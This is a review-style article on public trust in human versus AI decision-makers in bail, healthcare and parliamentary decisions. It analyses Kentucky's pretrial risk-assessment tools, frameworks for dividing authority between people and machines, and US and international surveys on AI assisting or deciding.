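# Public trust in machine and human decision-makers, and whether AI should only assist

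## Four ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine

Research on trust in machine and human decision-makers concerns how people respond when an institution lets a computer system take part in a decision about them. It draws on psychology, law, economics, medicine and public administration. It deals with high-stakes institutional decisions, in which a court, agency, hospital, employer or similar body seriously affects a person's liberty, health, income or status. Examples include refusing bail, stopping a disability benefit and rejecting a job applicant. Researchers study whether people would allow a machine into such decisions, whether they find the result fair, whether the machine does better than the official, and what officials do with its advice. Legislators and judges face the related policy question of whether AI should only assist, with a person making the decision and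 answering for it.

Much of the evidence about "AI judges" concerns tools that are closer to a checklist with points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most of the tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

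### One bail decision, four arrangements

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. Judge Megan Thornton had to decide whether to release him until trial or keep him in jail unless he paid bail. She set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) uses his case to introduce the work of the economist Alex Albright, who places bail decisions on a scale from no algorithm to a rule that dictates the outcome. The same case could be decided under any of four arrangements.

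**Human alone.** A court officer telephones the judge and describes the arrest and the defendant. In Kentucky, the judge then decides within a few minutes (Albright, *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, 2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge can use facts that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. She may also respond to things that predict little, such as White's demeanour or her own fatigue.

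**AI advises.** The judge has the same conversation, but the officer adds a risk category. The tool Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013 had twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant got two points for not having had a verified local address for at least a year, and seven for a new charge while another case was pending. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges were told the category but not the score. Kentucky has since switched to the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to predict missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial reform project APPR. With either tool, the judge still makes the decision.

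**AI decides with human review.** In this arrangement, software would set White's bail at $7,500 when the jail booked him, and the order would take effect at midnight unless a judge changed it. If she did nothing, he would stay in jail on the software's order. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person in this position a "switch", someone who can redirect a process that runs without her, while a "gate" is someone who must act before anything happens. They find this distinction implicit in an older ten-level scale of automation associated with *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At the fifth level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the sixth the human has a limited time to veto the action.

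A compulsory signature complicates this. If no bail order takes effect until the judge signs it, she is a gate, and Baum and Laux hold that she remains one however routine the signing becomes. But a judge who signs forty finished orders in an hour is in substance reviewing decisions the software has already made, even where the rulebook describes the software as an adviser. Whether the AI in such a court advises or decides depends on what the judge does before she signs, which an outsider can seldom see.

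**AI alone.** No person reviews the case before the decision takes effect. Kentucky came close to this between 2013 and 2017, when it phased in a programme that released people with low risk scores who were arrested for certain minor offenses, without a judge's review. Albright found that the programme cut the eligible group's hours in detention by more than 40%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests showed no statistically clear change. Court staff still entered the data and checked eligibility (Darcy, 2026, *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*), but they applied a rule and did not judge the case. The programme could only release people, and anyone it did not release went to a judge in the usual way, as White did. Allowing it to jail people without human review would be a much larger step.

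### What "supporting role" leaves open

A rule that AI may only assist excludes the last arrangement and probably the third. It leaves a wide range inside the second. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list information retrieval, document summaries, transcription, evidence evaluation and document assembly among the uses that courts have adopted or considered, besides risk scores. In White's case the possible help might look like this:

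| What the AI does | What the judge receives | What remains for her to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finds documents | His earlier cases and warrants | Which of them matter, how great the risk is, and what to do |
| Summarises the file | One page in place of the file | The risk and the outcome, on facts that the software selected |
| Scores the person | "Moderate risk" | Whether a moderate risk justifies bail |
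| Recommends an outcome | "No money bail" | Whether to depart from the recommendation |
| Drafts the ruling | An order with reasons, ready to sign | Whether to sign it or write another |

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) measures the effect of adding a recommendation to a risk score. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The calculation of the scores did not change. Just before the law, 90% of cases fell into those two categories, yet judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. Lenient decisions then rose by about half. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases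 near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

She explains this in terms of blame. People can see a judge's mistake only when the judge releases someone who then offends or fails to appear, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. If the judge releases someone on a recommendation, some of the blame moves to whoever issued it. This explanation fits the data, but the data don't show what the judges were thinking and cover only one state, Kentucky. Judges also don't always follow recommendations. In the court system described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

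Even when a statistical tool only gives a score, its designers have already chosen whether a 20%, 35% or 45% probability of reoffending counts as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a normative choice, since no amount of data can determine how many people a court should jail needlessly to prevent one crime.

Summaries and drafts narrow the judge's part in another way. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgment beside the machine from one who forms it through the machine. Their examples are a radiologist who examines the scan and the patient's history as well as the software's flags, and a surgeon who uses a digital overlay to see organs beneath the tissue. A judge who reads only a machine-written summary is like the surgeon. The judge can reject the summary's conclusion but has no way to notice that it left out a fact. On this reasoning, a summary may constrain the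 judge more than a score does, even though it sounds more modest.

The usual labels can refer to different ways of dividing a decision. Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" for a person without whom the system cannot produce a decision. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses the same phrase for an AI that does the task by itself and passes the difficult cases to a person, and uses "AI in the loop" for a person who uses AI as a tool. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) divides decision-making authority between people and AI into twenty types. The problem also arises in law. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A law that permits only "assistance" is unclear unless it specifies which rows of the table it allows.

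### Trust, reliance, acceptance and fairness

Suppose a woman with chest pain describes her symptoms to a chatbot on a Sunday night, and it tells her to go to an emergency department. She believes chatbots make things up, but she goes because her doctor's office is closed and she could die if she ignored good advice. She relies on the chatbot completely while having little trust in it. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a quarter of Americans said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. At the hospital, a program ranks the patients waiting for a scan and puts her last. She may accept the use of a program because the queue is long, but still resent that nobody asked her any questions first.

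The example involves trust, reliance, procedural fairness and acceptance, which are separate things. Trust is a willingness to be affected by a decision-maker one cannot fully check. Reliance is how far a person actually follows advice, whatever they say about trusting it. Procedural fairness is how fair the process of reaching a decision seems, apart from its outcome. A defendant can go free and still think the hearing was arbitrary. Acceptance is harder to define. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, define it as willingness to use AI, which suits a shopper or a doctor. But a defendant doesn't use the AI, so for institutional decisions acceptance has to mean willingness to let the institution use AI on one's own case.

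Trust and reliance do go together, but loosely. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how far people agreed with the advice. Participants with less trust sensibly spent more effort on the underlying evidence. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teachers more but relied more on AI, because it was available at any hour and they could make their mistakes in private. Interviews cannot establish how common that pattern is, but it means that trust cannot be inferred from use alone.

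The general public is similarly cautious. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey in which 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on parole without supervision. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, distinguished using a tool from trusting it fully.

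### Reading the numbers: Cohen's d and the confidence interval

Experimenters who compare human and machine decision-makers often report Cohen's d. In a hypothetical study, 200 people read about a judge who refuses bail, and another 200 read the same story with an AI in the judge's place. They all rate the fairness of the decision from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 5.0 for the human judge and 4.4 for the AI.

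Whether a gap of 0.6 points is large depends on how much people differ among themselves. The standard deviation measures this: it is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's rating and the group's average. Say that it is 1.5 points. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (4.4 − 5.0) / 1.5 = −0.4

The human's average is subtracted from the machine's, so a negative d means that people favour the human. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the original units, so a study with a 7-point scale can be compared with one that used a 100-point scale. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, regardless of sign. If d = −0.4 and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human judge gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader who saw the AI about 61 times in 100. The AI gets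 the higher rating the other 39 times, so an average preference of this size is far from general rejection of the AI.

The experimenters tested 400 people but want to draw conclusions about everyone, and a different 400 would have given a slightly different d. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 200 people in each group, the interval here runs from about −0.6 to −0.2, so the study supports a real preference for the human but leaves its size rather uncertain. With 50 in each group, it would run from −0.8 almost to zero, and the experimenters could barely claim to have found a preference. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for an unrealistic story or participants who had never seen a courtroom.

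### How the question changed, and what can answer it

In the 1950s, researchers mainly wanted to know whether clinical judgment or statistical formulas predicted better, following the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of the two. From 2015, researchers ran new experiments on why people reject a formula that predicts better than they do. The dispute is now about who should decide, because a language model can write a full ruling or diagnosis, with reasons, whereas a checklist can only give a judge a number and leave the decision to her.

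No single method can answer that question. Surveys make up nearly 60% of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed. They can show what people say they would permit, but respondents answer in the abstract and often picture very different machines. Vignette experiments, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one feature, can isolate the effect of replacing a judge with an AI, though participants have nothing at stake. Experiments with real choices and payments measure reliance directly, but usually on small tasks for small sums.

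Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about accuracy that people tend to confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. A tool that predicts better than judges will not improve their decisions if they disregard it. All accuracy comparisons also need an outcome to check against. For bail, researchers can check whether defendants were rearrested, but only those whom judges released. No comparable outcome exists for whether a sentence was just or an award of damages appropriate.

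Field studies cover real officials and real consequences, but their comparisons are weak because a court that adopts a tool often changes its rules in the same month. Kentucky's 2011 law, for example, both introduced recommendations and required judges to consider the scores. Individual cases, such as a welfare agency that let software cut people's benefits, show in detail how an arrangement can fail and who had the power to stop it. They cannot show how often such arrangements fail, because decisions that go well don't prompt investigations.

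## Surveys on how large a role people would give AI

Pollsters usually ask whether AI in general excites people, worries them or will do more good than harm. The answers are little help to a hospital choosing between software that advises a doctor and software that decides. A few recent surveys address that choice directly, and the largest are American and concern medicine.

### Eight tasks at the doctor's office

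Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, which Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*, describes as nationally representative. For each of eight tasks, they could accept AI doing it on its own, accept AI doing it if a human does a final review, or reject AI altogether.

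| Task | Not open to AI | AI, with a final human review | AI on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim decisions | 46% | 38% | 5% |
| Diagnosis | 41% | 47% | 3% |
| Explanation of lab results | 31% | 53% | 8% |
| Analysis of medical scans | 26% | 60% | 6% |
| Notes during an appointment | 23% | 56% | 13% |
| Prescription refills | 21% | 53% | 17% |
| Appointment scheduling | 18% | 44% | 29% |
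| Translation for a patient | 12% | 52% | 26% |

Each row falls about ten points short of 100, because the remaining respondents gave none of these three answers.

Hardly anyone would let AI read scans, diagnose patients or decide insurance claims alone. But the share of people who want no AI at all differs by task, from 26% for scans to 41% for diagnosis and 46% for insurance claims. The gap between scans and diagnosis is a little odd, since doctors often reach a diagnosis by reading a scan. Respondents may think of a scan as a measurement that goes to the doctor, and of a diagnosis as the doctor's own conclusion.

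More people reject AI for insurance claims than for diagnosis, even though an insurer can reverse a wrongly refused claim and a wrong diagnosis can kill the patient. Danger alone therefore doesn't explain the result. People may also be thinking about who runs the software. A doctor is supposed to be on the patient's side, while an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so a final review by the insurer's own staff may not reassure them. Some legislators share this worry. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that eight US states enacted laws in 2026 that limit insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage.

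People are much more comfortable with AI handling prescription refills, where 70% are open to it and 17% would have nobody check it. But ordering a refill is mostly a routine task, so these figures don't show whether people would accept AI making the medical judgment of whether a patient should stay on the drug.

The scheduling figures are a reason for caution about the whole table. Some 44% of respondents want a human to do a final review when AI books an appointment, which is 60% of those open to AI doing it. Few clinics would pay someone to check every booking. The question listed no drawbacks to the review, such as a longer wait or a higher bill, so respondents had little reason to turn it down. The 47% who chose review for diagnosis clearly don't want AI to diagnose alone, but it is much less certain that they have thought about what the review would involve.

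The review option also gets lost when journalists report the results. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reported that 41% don't want AI making a diagnosis "on its own", but that figure counts only the people who oppose AI making a diagnosis even with a human review. Another 47% would allow it only with a review, so 88% in total don't want AI to diagnose on its own.

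### Does it matter who decides first?

Pew didn't offer respondents the option that the word "assist" most naturally describes, in which the doctor makes the diagnosis and consults software along the way. Those who favoured it had to either accept a final review instead or reject AI.

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America did ask about it. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports the answers of 5,330 US adults. Some 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them, and 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. For two particular tasks, Gallup measured comfort with three arrangements:

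| Task | AI decides, and a doctor can override | A doctor decides, with some help from AI | No doctor takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Decisions about medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

The three shares for images add up to 118%, so respondents did not have to choose only one arrangement. For images, the two arrangements that involve a doctor are level within the margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. For medication, slightly more people are comfortable when AI decides first, though one would expect the opposite if the public wanted to confine AI to a supporting role. Removing the doctor lowers the share of people who are comfortable by about 40 points for both images and medication.

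People seem to want a doctor who can overrule the AI, and to care much less about who makes the first decision. If so, public opinion supports a ban on AI deciding alone, but it gives legislators little help in choosing between AI that advises and AI that decides with human review.

This conclusion is tentative, because equal totals don't show that individual patients are indifferent. If everyone rated both arrangements for images, the published figures could mean that nearly everyone was comfortable with both or neither, or that only 5% were comfortable with both and the rest were comfortable with just one but disagreed about which. The override question also mentions a safeguard explicitly, while the question about a doctor with "some assistance from AI" only implies one. Some respondents may have understood both questions as describing "a doctor and AI together".

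A power to override also doesn't guarantee that anybody looks at the decision. Gallup's overriding doctor could be one of Baum and Laux's "switches", who let a decision stand unless they step in, while Pew's final reviewer has to examine each case. A doctor who checks one prescription in fifty still "can override" the other forty-nine. Neither survey asked about such a doctor, so the 56% is evidence of support for an effective veto, but perhaps not for the kind a busy clinic would provide.

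Gallup also surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and 36% of them thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions subject to override. Thompson describes a 20-point gap between this figure and the 56% of patients who were comfortable, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 36% is a share of clinicians. A doctor who believes that 45% of her patients are comfortable underestimates the share by only 11 points, yet she gives the same answer as a colleague who believes that none are. Clinicians are probably too pessimistic, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure by how much.

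### Comfortable, uncomfortable and open

Pew also asked its respondents how they would feel if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said comfortable and 10% were not sure. Gallup's question gave AI a larger role, with AI making the decision, yet 56% were comfortable, almost twice the share in Pew's survey. The two surveys were five months apart, in June and November.

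The best explanation is that Gallup said explicitly that the doctor could overrule the machine. "Used AI for diagnoses" could mean that the doctor looked up a rare disease or that she left the diagnosis entirely to a program, and respondents had to guess which. The surveys also differ in their samples and dates, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Pew's own survey contains a similar gap, which differences in samples and dates can't explain. Half the respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis, almost all of them provided a human reviewed it, but only 30% were comfortable with their doctor using it for diagnoses and treatments. People can permit something that makes them uncomfortable. The answers about openness are probably more relevant to a rule about what hospitals may do, because they concern permission, but the answers about comfort are better for predicting how patients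 will feel in the consulting room.

The difference doesn't always run in the same direction. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents were open to AI analysing scans, with or without review, but only 53% of Gallup's were comfortable with AI reviewing their images subject to override. Analysing a scan can sound like a technical step, whereas Gallup's question also had AI making the decision.

In a survey of 1,000 adults for Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. In Gallup's survey, 49% were comfortable with AI making medication decisions, but Gallup had told them a doctor could step in, which helps explain the difference. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI, close to Pew's 30%.

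Small changes in a question can also create a false trend. An earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, reported in IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023), found 39% comfortable and 60% uncomfortable if their provider "relied on" AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. In 2026 the comfortable share was nine points lower, but the uncomfortable share was the same. Almost no one was unsure in the earlier survey, so most of the nine points probably went to "not sure". Pew had also replaced "relied on" with "used", which sounds milder and might be expected to raise comfort, so the two surveys can't establish a change in either direction.

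Few people would let AI decide alone, however the question is worded. Between 3% and 8% of Pew's respondents would let AI handle a scan, a lab result, a diagnosis or a claim alone, and 9% to 13% of Gallup's were comfortable with AI making decisions without a doctor. Gallup's figures may be higher because its respondents could be comfortable with several arrangements at once, while Pew's had to choose one. Pew respondents who would tolerate AI alone but preferred a review would therefore have chosen the review.

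A human veto may not address everything that makes people uncomfortable. Pew Research Center found Americans fairly evenly divided on whether AI would make diagnoses more accurate (29%) or less accurate (24%), with 31% not sure. They were far more negative about the patient-doctor relationship, which 47% expected to get worse and 10% better, and the security of health records, which 51% expected to get worse and 8% better. A doctor can overrule a wrong diagnosis, but that power doesn't help a patient whose records have leaked. In Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 63% also wanted more say of their own over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

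### Is openness falling?

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) has the clearest evidence of a decline. SSRS polled 1,007 adults for the center in January 2026, and 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed that AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.5 points. If the 2024 sample was about as large, chance could explain a difference of about five points between the two polls, but is unlikely to explain a difference of ten.

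Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual hype cycle of a new technology and expects openness to rise again within two to five years. His explanation is a guess, and another plausible one is that people found mistakes when they used chatbots, or read about somebody who did.

Gallup's researchers see the opposite trend. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that patients are growing more comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions. Both findings can be true because Ohio State's question didn't specify AI's role. Someone could say no because they disliked the idea of a chatbot replacing a nurse, yet still accept software that a doctor can overrule.

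Pew's national averages since 2022 hide large differences by age. The share of Americans who expect AI to improve patients' health barely moved, from 38% to 37%. Among adults under 30, it fell from 44% to 31%, while the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting improvement rose from 34% to 42%. Pew Research Center's *Adults with more education and higher incomes are slightly more comfortable* shows that young adults are also the most uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI, at 68%. At least for now, younger people are more resistant than older people, so these figures don't suggest that resistance will disappear as older patients die.

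Income matters even more than age. Some 43% of upper-income adults are comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnoses and treatments, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. This complicates the use of AI in institutional decisions, because the people who most often depend on a welfare office or a public hospital are among those least willing to have AI involved.

### Politicians, courts and other countries

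Medicine may be the field where people are most open to AI. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 19% expected this for the criminal justice system. AI experts were also more optimistic about medical care (84%) than criminal justice (32%). These figures measure general expectations rather than views on AI's role, but they suggest that Gallup's 56% may not apply to bail hearings. Support for letting AI decide alone seems similar in the two fields, though, since about the same share accepted unsupervised parole decisions in the Rutgers survey as accepted unsupervised medical decisions in Gallup's.

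The best comparison from outside the US concerns parliaments. For *Democracy by algorithm* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in the UK and Japan in November 2024 how far they would support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The scale ran from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The researchers analysed complete answers from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan.

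| | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps parliamentarians decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

British respondents rated an AI politician 0.72 points lower than an AI adviser (Cohen's d of about −0.7). In Japan the gap was only 0.27 points (about −0.2), and respondents were cool towards both. The distinction between assisting and deciding, which seems natural in British and American debate, may therefore matter less elsewhere.

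All four averages, including the two for AI that helps, are below the scale's midpoint of 3. Almost half the British respondents chose "do not support at all" even for AI that helps parliamentarians. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release about the study, is more positive and describes many voters as open to MPs using AI to sift evidence, analyse data or test policies. The two survey questions didn't mention any of those tasks. People might well be more supportive if asked about sifting evidence, as they are of note-taking in medicine, but these data can't show that.

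Pickering and colleagues also found that UK respondents with university degrees were more favourable than others to AI helping MPs and less favourable to AI replacing them. In both countries, people with more trust in the government were more likely to support AI assistance. This correlation from a single survey is weak evidence against the idea that people turn to machines because they have given up on politicians.

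Legislatures are also a special case because citizens elect MPs to exercise judgment on their behalf and can vote them out. Patients don't elect radiologists, and may be content if their scans are read correctly. Some resistance to AI in parliament is therefore resistance to losing a representative, and wouldn't carry over to a tax office.

There is less evidence from the rest of the world. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the US and Britain, and support varies widely with the task. The market research company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks in products and services that use AI. But this doesn't show whether they would want AI to decide court cases. Being more receptive than another country also doesn't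 imply support, since the Japanese were more receptive to AI politicians than the British but still opposed them.

### What respondents have to go on

Many people answer these questions without knowing whether they have ever encountered such a system. In Pew Research Center's survey on transparency, 16% of Americans said that a healthcare provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure. Some of the 37% are probably wrong, because 53% of primary care doctors in Gallup's survey of clinicians had used AI to review test results or images, and they did not have to tell their patients.

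Inexperience could bias the answers either way. Patients may trust a doctor to catch the software's mistakes because they have never seen it make one, or they may see only the risk because they have never benefited from it. Respondents could also ask for a human review without waiting three weeks for it, and reject AI without giving up an earlier appointment or a more accurate result. Someone who tells a pollster that she wants no AI in her diagnosis might accept it at night in a hospital with no radiologist on duty.

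The human in these questions is also hypothetical. Pew's respondents read about "a human" who does a final review, and Gallup's read about a doctor who can overrule the machine. Neither description covers whether the reviewer is competent, has time to look at the case, or is on the patient's side. People who trust their doctor would value the same right of review very differently from people who think the insurance clerk wants to refuse their claim.

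## Surveys on whether people still trust human decision-makers

Commentators often claim that people have lost trust in the judges, doctors, officials and politicians who would hold a veto over AI, and that people now trust AI more. These two claims need different evidence, because someone can lose trust in courts without wanting AI to run them.

### How far trust has fallen

Since the 1970s, Gallup has asked Americans how much confidence they have in institutions, such as the Supreme Court, and how they rate the honesty and ethical standards of people in particular jobs. The latest confidence figures come from Gallup's (2026) telephone interviews with 1,001 adults in June. The honesty ratings for doctors and members of Congress come from the December 2025 poll in Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, and the other honesty ratings come from its December 2024 poll.

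| | What people rated | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Honesty | 47% (2010) | 28% (2024) |
| Supreme Court | Confidence | 50% (1998) | 27% (2026) |
| Criminal justice system | Confidence | 24% (1998) | 17% (2026) |
| Doctors | Honesty | 64% (2008) | 57% (2025) |
| Medical system | Confidence | 40% (1998) | 28% (2026) |
| Local officeholders | Honesty | 20% (2010) | 20% (2024) |
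| Members of Congress | Honesty | 12% (2008) | 7% (2025) |
| Congress | Confidence | 28% (1998) | 9% (2026) |

The confidence rows count people who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot", and the honesty rows count those who answered "very high" or "high".

Judges' honesty ratings have fallen furthest. More than half of the fall came between 2022 and 2024, when the share of Americans who rated their honesty highly dropped from 39% to 28%. Gallup separately measures approval of the Supreme Court's performance, which reached a record low of 33% in July 2026, according to Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026).

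Doctors' rating stayed between 64% and 70% from 2008 to 2019, jumped to 77% in the first year of the pandemic and then fell to 57%. The size of the fall therefore depends on the starting year: it is 20 points from the peak, but seven from the bottom of the earlier range. Few people trusted members of Congress to begin with. Trust in local officeholders hasn't fallen, although that term suggests mayors and councillors more than the caseworkers who decide benefit claims.

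Americans rate doctors much more highly than "the medical system", which also covers bills, insurers and waiting times. The rating of doctors is therefore a better guide to whom people would trust with a diagnosis. Low confidence is also not the same as distrust. In June 2026, 39% had "some" confidence in the medical system, and 32% had very little. In the 2024 poll, 43% thought judges' honesty was average, and 26% thought it was low or very low.

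Republicans and Democrats differ in which judges they trust, which suggests that people object to particular judges more than to human judgment itself. In June 2026, 52% of Republicans had confidence in the Supreme Court, compared with 12% of Democrats. But when a December 2024 poll asked about judges in general, Republicans were more critical, with 16% rating judges' honesty highly, compared with 30% of Democrats. The polls are 18 months apart and the party subgroups are small, but the gaps are probably too wide to be due to chance.

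Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* similarly concludes that confidence now varies with who holds political power. It also lists recessions, the backlash against COVID-19 policies and the Supreme Court's Dobbs decision on abortion among the likely causes of the decline. An AI judge might not escape such disputes, since politicians or their appointees would have to choose the system and its rules. All these figures are American and may not apply well to countries where courts are less involved in party politics.

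### Do people trust chatbots more?

The most striking evidence that people trust AI more comes from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more influence over how AI develops. According to *Global Dialogues*, each round has about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a discussion platform where they answer questions and respond to one another's ideas.

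The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that, across three survey rounds between March and August 2025, 38% of respondents trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes this view to "the global public", but 38% is a minority. The snapshot also describes agreement as rising slightly with each round, but it had fallen to 36.6% by the ninth round.

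In the fourth round of the same project, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* restates this as 58% of people trusting chatbots more than elected representatives. That doesn't follow, because the two percentages come from separate questions.

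If 58 of 100 participants trust their chatbot and 28 trust elected officials, then between 30 and 58 trust the chatbot but not the officials. The number is 30 if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, and 58 if none of them do. The published shares don't show where in that range the number falls, and they leave out degrees of trust. A person who trusts both or neither may still trust one more than the other. So at least 30% trusted their chatbot more than elected officials, but the true share could be well below 58% or even above it. The project publishes its data openly, so anyone could count how many participants trust both.

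The question also compares very different things. A chatbot is a product that people choose, use in private and can drop for a rival, and it can't tax or jail them. An elected representative has to weigh constituents' competing interests and will sometimes decide against the person answering the survey. An AI in public office, such as the system Albania has named a minister, would have to do that too, and people might trust it less once it had refused them something. People may also care who built it. In *How the World Lives with AI*, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

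### Who takes part in Global Dialogues

The project's participants are far from representative of the world's population, although the project describes them as "a representative sample of the globe". Hadfield, the project's own researcher, showed this in *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) by comparing seven rounds with the world's population by country, gender and age. Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but then a few individuals have a large influence on the result. After this correction, a typical round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189, so the margin of error for a result of 38% is about seven points instead of three.

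Weighting also can't add the opinions of people who never take part. In its account of the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that participants need reliable internet access and are mostly urban and young, with 67% under 35. People who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with chatbots than people who don't.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It included about 1,000 people per country, as many as Global Dialogues recruits for the whole world. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources or AI in general. They described the healthcare and human resources systems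 as informing decisions about treatment or hiring, so those answers concern AI that advises.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly, but about half didn't feel they understood it or when and how it is used. Many people who say that AI could decide better than a politician may therefore be judging by how well a chatbot answers their own questions.

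### Does distrust of institutions lead people to prefer AI?

Someone who believes that their local welfare office treats people unfairly might welcome software in place of its staff, or might expect the office to use the software to treat people unfairly faster. If the first reaction were typical, people who distrust institutions would favor AI more than people who trust them.

In most of the available surveys, people who trust human institutions less also tend to trust AI less. In the US sample in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), trust in AI had a correlation of 0.39 with trust in government, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in trust in AI. The correlation with trust in industry was much stronger, at 0.67, which accounts for about 45%. The British and Japanese survey on AI in parliament had results in the same direction.

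Only 20% of Americans aged 18 to 34 had confidence in the medical system in Gallup's June poll, compared with 34% of those aged 55 and over. Young adults were also the most uncomfortable with their doctor using AI in Pew's survey that month. Because these were separate polls, they can't show that the same young people distrust both the medical system and doctors' use of AI.

In the 2025 study *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 3,594 participants gave their government an average trust score of 3.01 out of 7. Of these participants, 49% wanted it to use less AI, 32% thought the level was right and 19% wanted more. Low trust in government therefore doesn't have to produce a demand for government by AI. But these figures have a similar limit. They don't link the two answers, so the 19% could include many of the people with the lowest trust.

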